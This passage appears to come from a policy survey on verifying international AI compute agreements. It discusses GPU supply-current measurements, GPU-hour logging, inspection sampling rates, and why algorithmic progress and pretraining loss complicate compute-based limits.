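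Physical measurements can help narrow the uncertainty. Training and inference draw power in different patterns, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the supply current to an NVIDIA H200, including cases of training hidden within declared inference. On-site inspections are already possible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

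In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their GPU-hours by type of work and publish the totals. In their example, a company slows down by cutting research on new capabilities from 66% of its computation to 20%. They argue that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Rerunning a logged job could show whether it was training or inference, but not whether the company ran the inference for customers or for its own researchers, because the operations may be identical.

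### Compute as a measure of capability

Even an exact count of training compute becomes a poorer measure of what a model can do as algorithms improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the largest contributor to recent capability gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more.

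If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to examine about 60 of an owner's 100,000 chips each year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but 771 to catch one of 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

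Developers could instead base limits on a more direct measure of capability. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would agree not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss is computed by running a fixed model on a fixed text, so a dispute game could check a reported value if the developer had committed to the weights and a challenger had access to them. But the loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code.
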